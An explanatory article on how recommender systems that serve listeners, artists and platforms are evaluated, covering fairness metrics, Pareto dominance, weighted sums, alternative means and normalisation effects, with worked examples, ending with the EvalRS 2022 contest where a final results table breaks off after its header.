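# Separate Scores or One Score: Evaluating Recommender Systems That Serve Several Stakeholders

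## What multi-stakeholder evaluation measures

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large catalogue, such as songs, news articles, job openings or hotel rooms, and shows each person a short list of them. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes the task in three steps: predict how relevant each item is to a user, rank the items by predicted relevance, and show the user the top-ranked items. The predictions come from records of past behaviour, such as ratings, clicks and purchases.

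To test a recommender offline, researchers withhold some of the recorded user-item interactions, let the system build its lists from the rest, and check whether the withheld items appear near the top. They compute a score for each user and average them. In *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues accept this average as part of any evaluation but point out that it captures quality only as the end user experiences it. They define a multi-stakeholder evaluation as one that also assesses the recommendations separately for several groups with a stake in them. This produces several scores, and evaluators have to decide whether to report them side by side or combine them into one.

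### Who a recommender affects

Abdollahpouri and colleagues define a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the delivery of recommendations. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, sort stakeholders into six types. Consumers receive the recommendations. Providers create the items or are otherwise responsible for them. The platform, which Burke and colleagues call the system stakeholder, is the organisation that builds and runs the recommender. Upstream stakeholders are affected through a provider but do not supply items themselves. Downstream stakeholders are affected by a consumer's choices. For example, if a recommender suggests children's books to teachers, the children are downstream stakeholders. Third parties have no direct dealings with the system but have an interest in how it operates, such as a government agency that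 enforces non-discrimination law in hiring.

Their running example is a hypothetical music-streaming service.

| Type | In music streaming | Sample goals | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Songwriters | Income, recognition | Royalties, playlist inclusion |
| Provider | Artists, record labels | Income, a larger market | Revenue, exposure |
| Platform | The streaming service | Income, loyal customers | Revenue, customer retention |
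| Consumer | Listeners | Enjoyment, wellbeing | Ratings, reviews, sharing |
| Downstream | Concert venues | Income, schedule planning | Ticket and merchandise sales |

Artists fit more than one stakeholder category. Burke and colleagues list them with songwriters as upstream stakeholders in one place and treat them as providers in another, since the service recommends their performances. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds "subjects", the people an item is about, such as a community in a news story. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also mention food-delivery drivers, whose routes depend on which restaurants the app recommends.

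These groups often want different things from the same list. A streaming service may earn more by favouring popular artists and songs, which makes it harder for little-known artists to find an audience. Jannach's *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* gives the example of a hotel-booking site. A guest wants a room that is cheap and close to the centre. Property owners pay a commission on each booking and want as many suitable guests as possible to see their offers. The site can earn more commission by recommending slightly more expensive hotels, but it also has to give every property some chance of a booking, because owners who get none may leave.

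Burke and colleagues regard consumers, providers and the platform as the core parties of any multi-stakeholder evaluation. Interests differ within each of the three. Providers range from superstars to beginners, and departments inside one company can make competing demands on its recommender. The public datasets that researchers use hold little or no information about anyone except consumers, so researchers studying providers often have to work with what they can infer from the recommendation lists.

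### Consumer fairness and provider fairness

Burke (2017) introduced the distinction between fairness to consumers (C-fairness) and fairness to providers (P-fairness) in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*. Consumer fairness concerns the people who receive recommendations. Burke's example is a credit-card company that recommends credit offers. All the products come from one bank, so provider fairness is not an issue, but the company may steer some groups of customers towards worse offers than other groups get. Provider fairness concerns the people whose items the system recommends. Burke's example is Kiva, a site where members fund small loans to entrepreneurs around the world without earning interest. The lenders are in effect donors, and fairness concerns how their money is distributed among Kiva's partners in different places.

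Some platforms should be fair to both consumers and providers, which Burke calls CP-fairness. For example, a recommender for rental housing may need to show minority applicants properties similar to those it shows white applicants, and also to send well-qualified tenants to minority landlords at the same rate as to white landlords.

Providers, unlike consumers, cannot ask for a recommendation and have to wait until a suitable user arrives. Burke also warns against taking variety within each list as a sign that providers are doing well. A system could show every consumer the same varied list and never recommend most providers' items.

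To measure either term, researchers need a quantity to compare. According to *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), they have mostly used effectiveness for consumers and exposure for providers. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) follows the same division. Consumer-side work tries to reduce differences in performance across user groups, and provider-side work addresses the tendency of a few providers to get most of the traffic. Researchers usually aim for equality, but some reject that target. Rampisela cites an argument that paying users should get better recommendations than non-paying ones.

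### Hit rate, NDCG, exposure and the Gini index

Hit rate is the share of users whose top N recommendations include at least one relevant item. If seven listeners out of ten find something they like in their top ten, the hit rate at ten is 0.7. *Informed Dataset Selection* (2025) contrasts it with recall, which increases with each relevant item the system retrieves for a user. Hit rate requires only one relevant item, anywhere in the top N.

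Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives relevant items more credit the higher they appear in the list. An item at rank r contributes its relevance multiplied by 1/log₂(r + 1), so the first three positions carry weights of 1, 0.631 and 0.5. To normalise the score, an evaluator divides the total by the highest total that any ordering could give for that user.

Suppose a catalogue holds four songs, P, Q, R and S, each by a different artist, and a listener would enjoy only P and Q. The service shows three songs in the order S, P, Q.

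- Credit earned: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.131
- Best possible credit, with P and Q in the first two places: 1 + 0.631 = 1.631
- NDCG = 1.131 / 1.631 = 0.693

The score would have been 1 if P and Q had been in the first two places. The hit rate is 1 in either case, which is one reason to report more than one relevance metric. *Eval4DiRec* (2026), a framework for comparing one family of recommenders, uses hit rate, NDCG and two other relevance metrics, all computed over the top 20. An NDCG score is only as accurate as the record of what a user likes. Evaluators usually treat an item without a rating as irrelevant, so they can underestimate a system that finds good songs the listener has never heard.

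Exposure is the attention that an item can expect to receive. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) compute it with the same position weights as NDCG. An item at rank r in a user's list receives 1/log₂(r + 1), and its exposure is the sum over all users. This sum doesn't depend on relevance, so a song gains exposure even when it is recommended to a listener who dislikes it. For that reason, Abdollahpouri and colleagues list other provider metrics beside exposure: "hits", which count only recommendations that suit the user, and "reach", which counts how many different users see anything from a provider.

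The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, combines the exposures of all items into one number. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) give the formula in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*. One sorts the n items from least to most exposed, multiplies the exposure of the j-th item by 2j − n − 1, adds up the products, and divides by n times the total exposure. With four songs, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. An index of 0 means that all items have equal exposure, and higher values mean that exposure is more concentrated.

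Now suppose four listeners would all enjoy P and Q, and none of them wants R or S. One policy shows everyone P, Q and R, in that order. The exposures are 4 for P, 2.524 for Q, 2 for R and 0 for S, and the Gini index is (−2 + 2.524 + 12) / (4 × 8.524) = 0.367. Another policy rotates the songs, so the listeners get P-Q-R, Q-R-S, R-S-P and S-P-Q. Each song appears once in each position and gets an exposure of 2.131.

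| Policy | Hit rate | Mean NDCG | Gini index of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same list for everyone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.367 |
| Rotated lists | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.000 |

Rotation treats the artists equally but lowers the listeners' NDCG by about a third. An evaluator who measured only hit rate would have seen no difference.

The figure of 0.367 depends on several choices. Some researchers ignore position and count only appearances, which gives the first policy counts of 4, 4, 4 and 0 and a Gini index of 0.25. The formula's maximum for n items is (n − 1)/n, so if one of four songs received all the exposure, the index would be 0.75, not 1. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues treat such unreachable endpoints as a flaw in fairness measures and propose corrections.

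Very different distributions of exposure can also have the same Gini value. Exposures of 0, 4, 4 and 4 give 0.25, as do 2, 2, 2 and 6. In the first set, one artist gets no exposure, while in the second, every artist gets some and one gets half the total. Li, Feng and colleagues warn that methods with different exposure distributions can look equally fair when an evaluator reports one score.

To calculate a provider's exposure, Li, Cheng and colleagues add up the exposure of all the provider's items, whereas Li, Feng and colleagues take the average over the provider's catalogue. Consider a label with 100 songs at an exposure of 1 each, and a solo artist with two songs at 5 each. The label has ten times the artist's total exposure (100 against 10), but the artist has five times the label's average. Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things, so the choice between them can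 change which provider appears to get too little exposure.

### From values to a score vector

Choices like these are hard to defend if an evaluator makes them alone and for convenience. Burke and colleagues found that most earlier work either left the question of what stakeholders value implicit or skipped it. They propose a process with four stages:

1. Identify the stakeholders.
2. Articulate their values.
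3. Turn the values into metrics.
4. If needed, aggregate the metrics into an overall objective for the system.

Burke and colleagues illustrate the process with musical artists as the stakeholders. Artists value, among other things, a community of people who appreciate their style and the income that community brings. A more concrete goal that follows from these values is building an audience. Because real audience growth takes a long time to show, Burke and colleagues suggest a short-term stand-in. An artist's existing audience is defined as the users who played the artist's tracks more than some threshold number of times in, say, a month. The measure is the number of users outside that audience who were recommended one of the artist's songs and listened to it to the end, divided by the size of the existing audience.

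An artist with 200 regular listeners and 50 such newcomers would score 0.25, while a star with a million regular listeners and 50,000 newcomers would score 0.05. The star's low score is probably no cause for concern, because most people already know the music, but the same score for an emerging artist could mean that the recommender is doing little to help. Because a score's meaning depends on context, Burke and colleagues want stakeholders to check each metric against their goals. They also expect evaluators to go back and forth between the stages, for example when interviews with providers reveal a group nobody had considered.

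The third stage ends with a list of metrics, m1 to mn. Applying them to a recommender R gives its score vector:

S(R) = (s1, ..., sn), where si = mi(R)

Each entry is the system's score on one dimension, a quality that the evaluator measures separately. Burke and colleagues treat aggregation as optional, hence the words "if needed" in the fourth stage, and write that the vector may be sufficient for some applications. In other cases, they note, people want one overall measure, typically to decide which of two systems is better. They survey several strategies for producing one, from weighted sums to judgments by domain experts.

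### Pareto dominance and three invented systems

Some comparisons need no aggregate score. System A Pareto-dominates system B if A is at least as good as B on every dimension and better on at least one. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) state this definition for pairs of relevance and fairness scores in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, and it also applies to more than two scores. Whether a higher or lower score is better depends on the metric, with higher being better for NDCG and lower for the Gini index. In the song example, neither policy dominates the other because the shared list has a higher NDCG while the rotated lists distribute exposure more equally.

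The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no available alternative dominates, so it depends on which alternatives count as available. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues count every set of recommendations that a system could make for the users in a dataset. A company choosing between three finished systems has only three options, and a system on the frontier of those three may still fall well short of what is achievable.

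Here are three such systems, with invented scores. Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better throughout.

| System | Consumer relevance | Provider fairness | Platform revenue | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

B dominates C because it scores 0.05 higher on all three dimensions. Based on these scores, no one has a reason to choose C over B, however they weigh listeners, artists and revenue. A has a higher mean than C but does not dominate it, because C is much fairer to providers. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A scores 0.25 higher on relevance and 0.20 higher on revenue but 0.45 lower on provider fairness. The frontier is therefore A and B.

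Their means are identical. If an evaluator reports only 0.65 for each, what has a reader lost?

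## How a weighted sum offsets a loss with a gain

A reader who sees only the mean can't tell how fairly each system treats artists. Systems A and B both have a mean of 0.65, but A scores 0.20 on provider fairness and B scores 0.65. A system with scores of 1.00, 0.00 and 0.95 would also have a mean of 0.65, even though its provider fairness score is the lowest possible.

The mean is one kind of weighted sum. To compute a weighted sum, an evaluator multiplies each of a system's scores by a fixed weight and adds the results:

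W(R) = w1s1 + w2s2 + ... + wnsn

The weights are usually positive numbers that add up to 1. In the mean of three scores, each weight is 1/3. A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. The weights determine how high the first score has to be to make up for the second.

### Weights as exchange rates

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, work out the rate of compensation for indices that rank countries, and the same algebra applies to recommenders. Suppose a system loses one unit on dimension j. Its weighted sum falls by wj. A gain of x units on dimension r raises the sum by wr × x, so the gain cancels the loss when

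x = wj / wr

The ratio of two weights therefore determines how much one dimension must gain to offset a one-unit loss on another.

If the streaming service replaces B with A, consumer relevance rises by 0.25, platform revenue rises by 0.20 and provider fairness falls by 0.45. The relative weights of these three scores determine whether the weighted sum rises or falls.

| Weights for relevance, fairness, revenue | Relevance that offsets one unit of fairness | A | B |
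|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.650 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 2 | 0.538 | 0.650 |

With equal weights, the gains of 0.25 and 0.20 exactly cancel the loss of 0.45. In the second row, a unit of fairness is worth half a unit of relevance, so a relevance gain of 0.225 would offset the artists' loss. The listeners gain 0.25, which puts A ahead even without the revenue gain. In the third row, offsetting the same loss would take a combined gain of 0.90 on the other two dimensions, twice what A provides.

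These rates are the same at every score level. With equal weights, a 0.05 gain in relevance offsets a 0.05 loss in provider fairness, whether fairness falls from 0.65 to 0.60 or from 0.05 to 0.

People who choose weights often think of them as measures of importance. Munda and Nardo quote OECD guidance from 2003 that recommends giving greater weight to the more significant components, and they argue that this is a mistake in a weighted sum. The weights in a weighted sum set exchange rates between components, and these depend on the units of measurement, whereas importance does not. In their example, an index treats a loss of one percentage point of protected species as equal to a gain of 100 million euros in GDP, so the ratio of the two weights is 100 million. In a country of a million people, that gain is 100 euros per person, so if the index used GDP per person, the ratio would have to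 be 100, although nobody's view of nature or income had changed. Putting all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not remove the problem, because the weights then depend on how the evaluator rescaled the scores.

Munda and Nardo recommend deriving the weights from judgements about concrete trade-offs. Someone compares two options that differ on only two dimensions and adjusts one of the scores until the options seem equally good. For example, a judge might consider B as good as a system with 0.20 more relevance and 0.10 less provider fairness. Fairness must then have twice the weight of relevance. If the judge would also trade relevance for revenue one for one, the weights must be 0.25 for relevance, 0.50 for fairness and 0.25 for revenue. For n dimensions, n − 1 such judgements and the rule that the weights add up to 1 are enough to determine all the weights.

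Munda and Nardo admit that setting an exchange rate between scores is much harder than rating their importance, and it works only if the scores are certain. With recommenders, a listener and an artist will also probably not name the same rate. Burke and colleagues expect that evaluators will need to involve the main stakeholders in setting these trade-offs.

### Compensatory masking

Weighted sums can hide serious errors outside recommender systems too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) discusses software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software can transcribe nearly every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. An average over all the fields of a document dilutes that error with many correct but unimportant fields.

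Lonkar's "compensatory masking" proposition applies to every weighted sum of two or more scores between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. Whichever dimension is considered critical, there are two possible systems, X and Y, such that X has the higher weighted sum but Y has the higher score on that dimension.

The proof constructs them. Let w be the weight of the critical dimension. It is less than 1, because the other weights are positive.

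1. Give X a score of 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on all the others. Its weighted sum is 1 − w.
2. Give Y the same score b on every dimension, where b is more than 0 but less than 1 − w. Its weighted sum is b.
3. X has the higher sum, since 1 − w is greater than b. Y has the higher critical score, since b is greater than 0.

With five dimensions weighted 0.2 each, X gets 0.8 despite scoring 0 on the critical dimension, so it ranks above a system that scores 0.7 on all five. Giving the critical dimension more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At a weight of 0.5, X still ranks above any system that scores below 0.5 on every dimension. Adding more equally weighted dimensions makes the problem worse because each one then counts for less, and with ten, X would get 0.9.

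The proposition is only that such pairs are possible, not that evaluators often meet them. One published score profile matches X exactly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reanalyses test results for GPT-4, a 2023 language model. GPT-4's general-knowledge score had five equally weighted parts. The model scored 100 on four of them and 0 on the fifth, knowledge of culture, for an average of 80.

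Under Lonkar's argument, weighted sums can still rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, for instance by passing a minimum threshold on each, but a high sum is no evidence that a system meets those requirements.

### Undominated systems that no weights select

A weighted sum preserves Pareto dominance as long as every weight is positive. A dominating system is better on at least one dimension and worse on none, so its sum is always higher. For example, B beats C by 0.05 under any weights. So no available system dominates the one with the highest sum, a result that *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states as a theorem for engineering design. The guarantee fails if a weight is zero. An evaluator who gave provider fairness no weight would score A the same as a system that matched it on relevance and revenue but was worse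 for artists.

The converse is false. A system can have a higher sum than another without dominating it, as X does in the example above. A system can also be undominated and still lose under every possible choice of weights. Consider three systems with two scores each:

- System D: (1, 0)
- System E: (0, 1)
- System F: (0.45, 0.45)

Neither D nor E dominates F, because each scores 0 on a dimension where F scores 0.45. If the first dimension has a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, D's sum is w, E's is 1 − w and F's is 0.45. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so F never wins. An evaluator who tried every weight from 0 to 1 would conclude that only the two extremes, D and E, were worth considering.

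On a graph of the two scores, F lies below the straight line from D to E. The standard term for such an option is "unsupported". The documentation for *ParetoChat* (2026), an interface for exploring trade-offs by chatting with a language model, warns that weighted sums may miss unsupported options when the set of choices is discrete. A company choosing among a few finished recommenders has a discrete set of choices. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), a tutorial for recommender researchers, gives the same warning and adds that evenly spaced weights may not produce evenly spaced trade-offs.

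Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested this on a continuous frontier with two costs. The frontier curves away from the point where both costs are zero. Frommann sampled 10,001 points along it and found the one with the lowest weighted sum for each of 99 weights between 0.01 and 0.99. Only the endpoints, where one cost is 0 and the other is 1, ever had the lowest sum. The most balanced point costs about 0.562 on both dimensions, while at least one endpoint always has a weighted cost of 0.5 or less. Changing the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from one endpoint to the other.

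Unsupported systems also occur in recommender experiments. Rampisela and colleagues tested several recommendation models on Lastfm, a dataset of music listening. They measured relevance with NDCG and fairness with entropy, which is higher when recommendations are spread more evenly across items. Three of their results are below, where "GS" marks a version whose lists were re-ranked to make them fairer.

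| System | NDCG | Fairness (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| NCL + GS | 0.252 | 0.705 |
| MultiVAE | 0.247 | 0.707 |
| MultiVAE + GS | 0.235 | 0.740 |

Neither NCL + GS nor MultiVAE + GS dominates MultiVAE. Its weighted sum is higher than that of NCL + GS only if the weight on NDCG is below 0.286, and higher than that of MultiVAE + GS only if the weight is above 0.733, so no weight gives it the highest sum of the three. The differences are tiny, so a company might not lose much by overlooking MultiVAE here, but an evaluator who looked only at weighted sums wouldn't know it was an option.

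A platform could try to do better than F by serving a random half of its users with D and the other half with E. If both scores were averages over users, the mixture would score about 0.5 on each and dominate F. Mean NDCG is such an average, but the Gini index of exposure depends on the total exposure each item gets across all users, so the evaluator would have to measure the mixture directly.

### Geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum

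Other aggregate scores penalise imbalance, including the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n scores), the harmonic mean (n divided by the sum of their reciprocals) and the minimum. Rampisela and colleagues list the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means among the existing ways to combine relevance and fairness.

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, treat all four as members of one family. To compute a member of this family, one raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The arithmetic mean has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as p approaches minus infinity. With equal weights, the amount of dimension k that offsets a small loss on dimension j, per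 unit lost, is

(sk / sj)^(1 − p)

For the arithmetic mean, the exponent is 0, so the rate is always 1. For the other means, the rate rises as sj falls, so each further loss on a weak dimension is harder to offset. System A scores 0.90 on relevance and 0.20 on provider fairness, a ratio of 4.5.

| Aggregate score | A | B | C | Relevance that offsets one unit of fairness in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
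| Arithmetic mean | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 4.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.412 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 20.25 |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.650 | 0.600 | No amount is enough |

B and C keep the same scores throughout because they are perfectly balanced. A drops from joint first to last, behind even C, which B dominates. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that generate long videos, uses the geometric mean for this reason. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same arithmetic mean as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335.

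All three alternatives can also select balanced systems that a weighted sum would never select. Systems D and E each have a zero, so they score 0 on the geometric mean and the minimum, and on the harmonic mean if one takes its limit at zero. F scores 0.45 on all three. In Frommann's test, a score based on the geometric mean and one based on the worst weighted cost both reached points in the middle of the curved frontier. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that, with suitable weights, a worst-case score can reach every undominated outcome, whatever the shape of the frontier.

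The geometric and harmonic means, however, only reduce compensation. In the example with five equally weighted dimensions, if X scores 0.2 on the critical dimension instead of 0, its geometric mean is 0.725, so it still beats the system that scores 0.7 on everything. X wins under the geometric mean whenever its critical score is above 0.168, and under the harmonic mean whenever it is above about 0.318. Only the minimum fully prevents X from offsetting a low critical score, because X would need more than 0.7 on that dimension to win.

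Another problem is that a small change in a score close to zero can change the geometric mean a lot. Suppose A's provider fairness were 0.02, which would make its geometric mean 0.248. If the evaluator repeated the measurement and got 0.002, a difference that could easily be noise, the geometric mean would fall by more than half, to 0.115, while the arithmetic mean would only fall from 0.590 to 0.584. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive. *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction* (2026) gives the example of 0.9 and 0.01, whose harmonic mean is 0.020, so the score of 0.9 hardly affects the result.

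The geometric mean is zero whenever any one score is zero, so options with different weaknesses can tie. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on an invented dataset of ten countries. One country had the worst values on both environmental indicators, and another had the worst on life expectancy, education and income. Both had a geometric mean of 0 and tied for last place. A zero on an indicator meant only that no other country in the dataset did worse, not that the country had no income or education. Likewise, a recommender with a provider-fairness score of 0 would get a geometric mean of 0 whether its relevance was 0.1 or 0.9, even though the system with 0.9 dominates the other.

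Some evaluators avoid this by replacing every zero with a small positive number, but that number can determine the result. Fourati uses 0.000001, on a scale where 1 is the top score. GPT-4's geometric mean for general knowledge is then 6.3 out of 100, compared with an arithmetic mean of 80. With the same test results, a replacement value of 0.001 would have given a geometric mean of 25.1, and 0.01 would have given 39.8.

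The minimum is easier to explain, but it depends on a single dimension. A's minimum would stay at 0.20 whether its relevance and revenue both rose to 1 or both fell to 0.20, so the minimum doesn't distinguish A from a system that A dominates. Frommann's worst-case score breaks such ties by adding one-thousandth of the weighted sum, but this doesn't help with near-ties. A system that scored 0.21 on all three dimensions would beat A, although it would score only 0.01 higher for artists, 0.69 lower for listeners and 0.64 lower for the platform.

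In the ten-country comparison, the arithmetic and geometric means produced similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation between the arithmetic mean and the minimum was 0.88, and no country moved by more than two places. The data were fictitious and covered only ten countries, so these figures only illustrate the effect and don't estimate its size for recommenders. Across all the methods compared, the main disagreements were about countries with very uneven scores. Recommenders that trade provider fairness for relevance, as A does, also have uneven scores.

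### When compensation is justified

Compensation is sometimes acceptable. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper about evaluating AI systems, treats whether gains on one component may offset failures on another as dependent on how someone intends to use the score. In a recommender, the answer depends largely on who loses and who gains.

The case for a weighted sum is clearest when the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. A hotel guest may accept a longer walk to the centre in return for a cheaper room, and can judge whether the exchange was worth it. A booking site that ranks rooms by a weighted sum of price and distance is trying to predict that judgement. Ranking by the minimum of the two scores would ignore any saving on price as long as distance was the worse score. Similarly, a listener might accept slightly less relevant songs in return for more variety.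 This reasoning applies to individuals, so if one group of listeners gets the variety and another gets the less relevant songs, the fact that they are all consumers doesn't make the exchange fair.

Replacing B with A, by contrast, gives listeners better recommendations and earns the platform more, but distributes exposure less equally among artists. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025) found a similar split in a simulation where users could switch between recommendation algorithms: policies on how much of their profile users could take with them had advantages and disadvantages for different groups of stakeholders. A single total would offset one group's losses with another's gains, as if one person had experienced both.

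Such an exchange is easier to defend if the winners compensate the losers. The streaming service could use some of the extra revenue to pay higher royalties to the artists who lost exposure. If those artists agreed that the payment made up for the loss, they would have no complaint about the switch to A. But A's mean is 0.65 whether or not the service pays them anything. An evaluator who relies on this defence has to check that the money reaches those artists rather than stars, for example by adding the income of little-known artists to the score vector. Money may also be a poor replacement for an audience, which Burke and colleagues think is one of the things artists want from a streaming service.

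Some people would let one group's gain offset another's loss even without a payment. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues prefer to limit such compensation, but they acknowledge that a utilitarian may give total wellbeing priority over how it is distributed. On that view, A could be better than B if listeners and the platform gain more than artists lose. This argument requires scores that measure wellbeing in a common unit, and putting them all on a scale from 0 to 1 does not give them one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* makes this point about tests of legal and quantitative skill, where an increase of 0.05 need not be the same improvement in both. The equal weights that put A level with B assume, without support from the scores themselves, that 0.25 of relevance and 0.20 of revenue are together worth as much as 0.45 of provider fairness.

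## How scaling changes the real weights

Two dimensions with equal weights have equal influence on a ranking only if the systems differ by similar amounts on both. Suppose an evaluator averages relevance and provider fairness for ten recommenders. If relevance ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 and fairness from 0.50 to 0.52, differences in fairness can change a system's average by at most 0.01, while differences in relevance can change it by up to 0.35. The ranking then depends almost entirely on relevance, even though fairness has a weight of 50%.

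Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure this influence by squaring the correlation between each dimension and the aggregate score. In their example, a university dean ranks staff by the plain average of three uncorrelated scores, for publications, teaching and administration. The publication scores have a variance of 7, and the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variation in the average, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for the last two, which must be a slip, because the three shares have to add up to 1.)

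The dean could standardise the scores by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. All three would then vary equally, but correlations could still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlations with the average are 0.66 each for teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. Teaching then counts nearly three times as much as publications, although the formula gives them equal weight. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) makes the general point that standardised scores contribute more to the total when they correlate more strongly with the others.

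Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated importance of a component often differed greatly from its measured influence. In many cases, no set of positive weights would have produced the importance the developers wanted, because the components were too closely correlated.

### How a losing system can decide the winner

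Normalisation is meant to make scores from different metrics comparable. The most common method in composite indices is min-max scaling, which puts the lowest score on each dimension at 0 and the highest at 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If lower values are better, the evaluator reverses the sign first. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build predictive models from tables of data, uses this method to combine results from several competitions, giving the best model in each a 1 and the worst a 0.

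Dividing each score by the range of scores on its dimension changes how much a gain on one dimension offsets a loss on another. If dimension k has a weight of w_k, one unit of the original score adds w_k / range_k to the total. A dimension on which the systems have similar scores therefore gets a larger real weight, and that weight depends on which systems the evaluator includes.

Here are four invented systems, unrelated to A, B and C. The first score measures consumer relevance and the second measures provider fairness.

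- System G: (0.30, 0.60)
- System H: (0.20, 0.70)
- System J: (0.10, 0.62)
- System K: (0.25, 0.20)

G and H have the same mean, 0.45. They also tie after min-max scaling if they are the only systems in the comparison. The table shows the results when the evaluator adds J or K, with equal weights throughout.

| Systems compared | Range of relevance | Range of fairness | G | H | Third system | Winner |
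|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, H | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | Tie |
| G, H, J | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | H |
| G, H, K | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | G |

J has the lowest relevance, so adding it doubles the range of relevance and halves the value of G's lead in relevance. K has very low fairness, so adding it makes the range of fairness five times as wide and cuts the value of H's lead in fairness to a fifth. The added system comes last both times, since H dominates J and G dominates K. A team that wanted G to win could still make it win by adding K to the comparison.

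Standardising the scores produces the same two reversals, because the mean and standard deviation also depend on the systems in the comparison. Another approach is to discard the scores and add up ranks. *An Analysis of Approaches Taken in the ACM RecSys Challenge 2018* (2018) describes how the organisers of a contest on extending music playlists did this for three metrics. Ranks solve the problem of unequal scales. *What are the best systems?* (2022) reports a test with synthetic scores in which doubling the scores on one task produced an error of more than 90% in a ranking by means but did not change a ranking based on ranks.

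But ranks don't prevent the reversals. With J in the comparison, H wins with a rank total of 3, against 4 for G and 5 for J. With K instead, G wins with 3, against 4 for H and 5 for K. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) describes this problem in tests of optimisation algorithms and argues that a comparison of two algorithms should depend only on how those two perform. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to language-model benchmarks, counts how often a new system changes the ranking under each rule. Ranks also discard the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.001 can count as much as a lead of 0.1.

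An evaluator can prevent these reversals by fixing the two ends of the scale in advance. G's and H's scores would then stay the same whatever else was in the comparison. However, the choice of endpoints still determines how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another, as the organisers of a recommender contest found in 2022.

### The EvalRS 2022 challenge

EvalRS was a contest at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. In *EvalRS*, Tagliabue, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) say they wanted to test recommenders on more than accuracy. They call a single score a "lossy projection" because small gains on popular items can offset much worse results for some group of users. However, they still had to combine the results to pick a winner.

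More than 150 people in 50 teams took part. The data came from the music service Last.fm and covered about 120,000 users, 821,000 songs and 38 million listening events. In each of four test runs, the evaluation script drew a random quarter of the users and withheld one song from each user's history, and the team's system recommended 100 songs to each user. The script then computed nine scores:

- Two measured accuracy: hit rate over the 100 songs, and mean reciprocal rank, which gave more credit the higher the withheld song appeared.
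- Five measured fairness between groups. The script divided the test cases by gender, country, length of listening history, song popularity or artist popularity. It compared the miss rate (the share of withheld songs that the system failed to find) in each group with the overall miss rate, averaged the differences and put a minus sign in front, so that 0 was the best possible score.
- Two measured behaviour. "Be less wrong" assessed how similar a wrong recommendation was to the withheld song. "Latent diversity" was itself a weighted sum, with 0.3 on the variety of the list and −0.7 on its distance from the withheld song.

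Gender, country and listening history concern consumers. Song and artist popularity are closer to provider fairness, although these tests measured accuracy and not exposure.

The contest had two phases. In the first, the leaderboard score was the plain average of the nine results, and the organisers used this phase to learn how hard each test was. Park, Kim and Kim, in *Item-based variational auto-encoder for fair music recommendation*, report first-phase results for several models, including the two below. One is a neural network and the other uses matrix factorisation, an older technique.

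| Model | Hit rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Sum of five fairness scores | Be less wrong | Latent diversity | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
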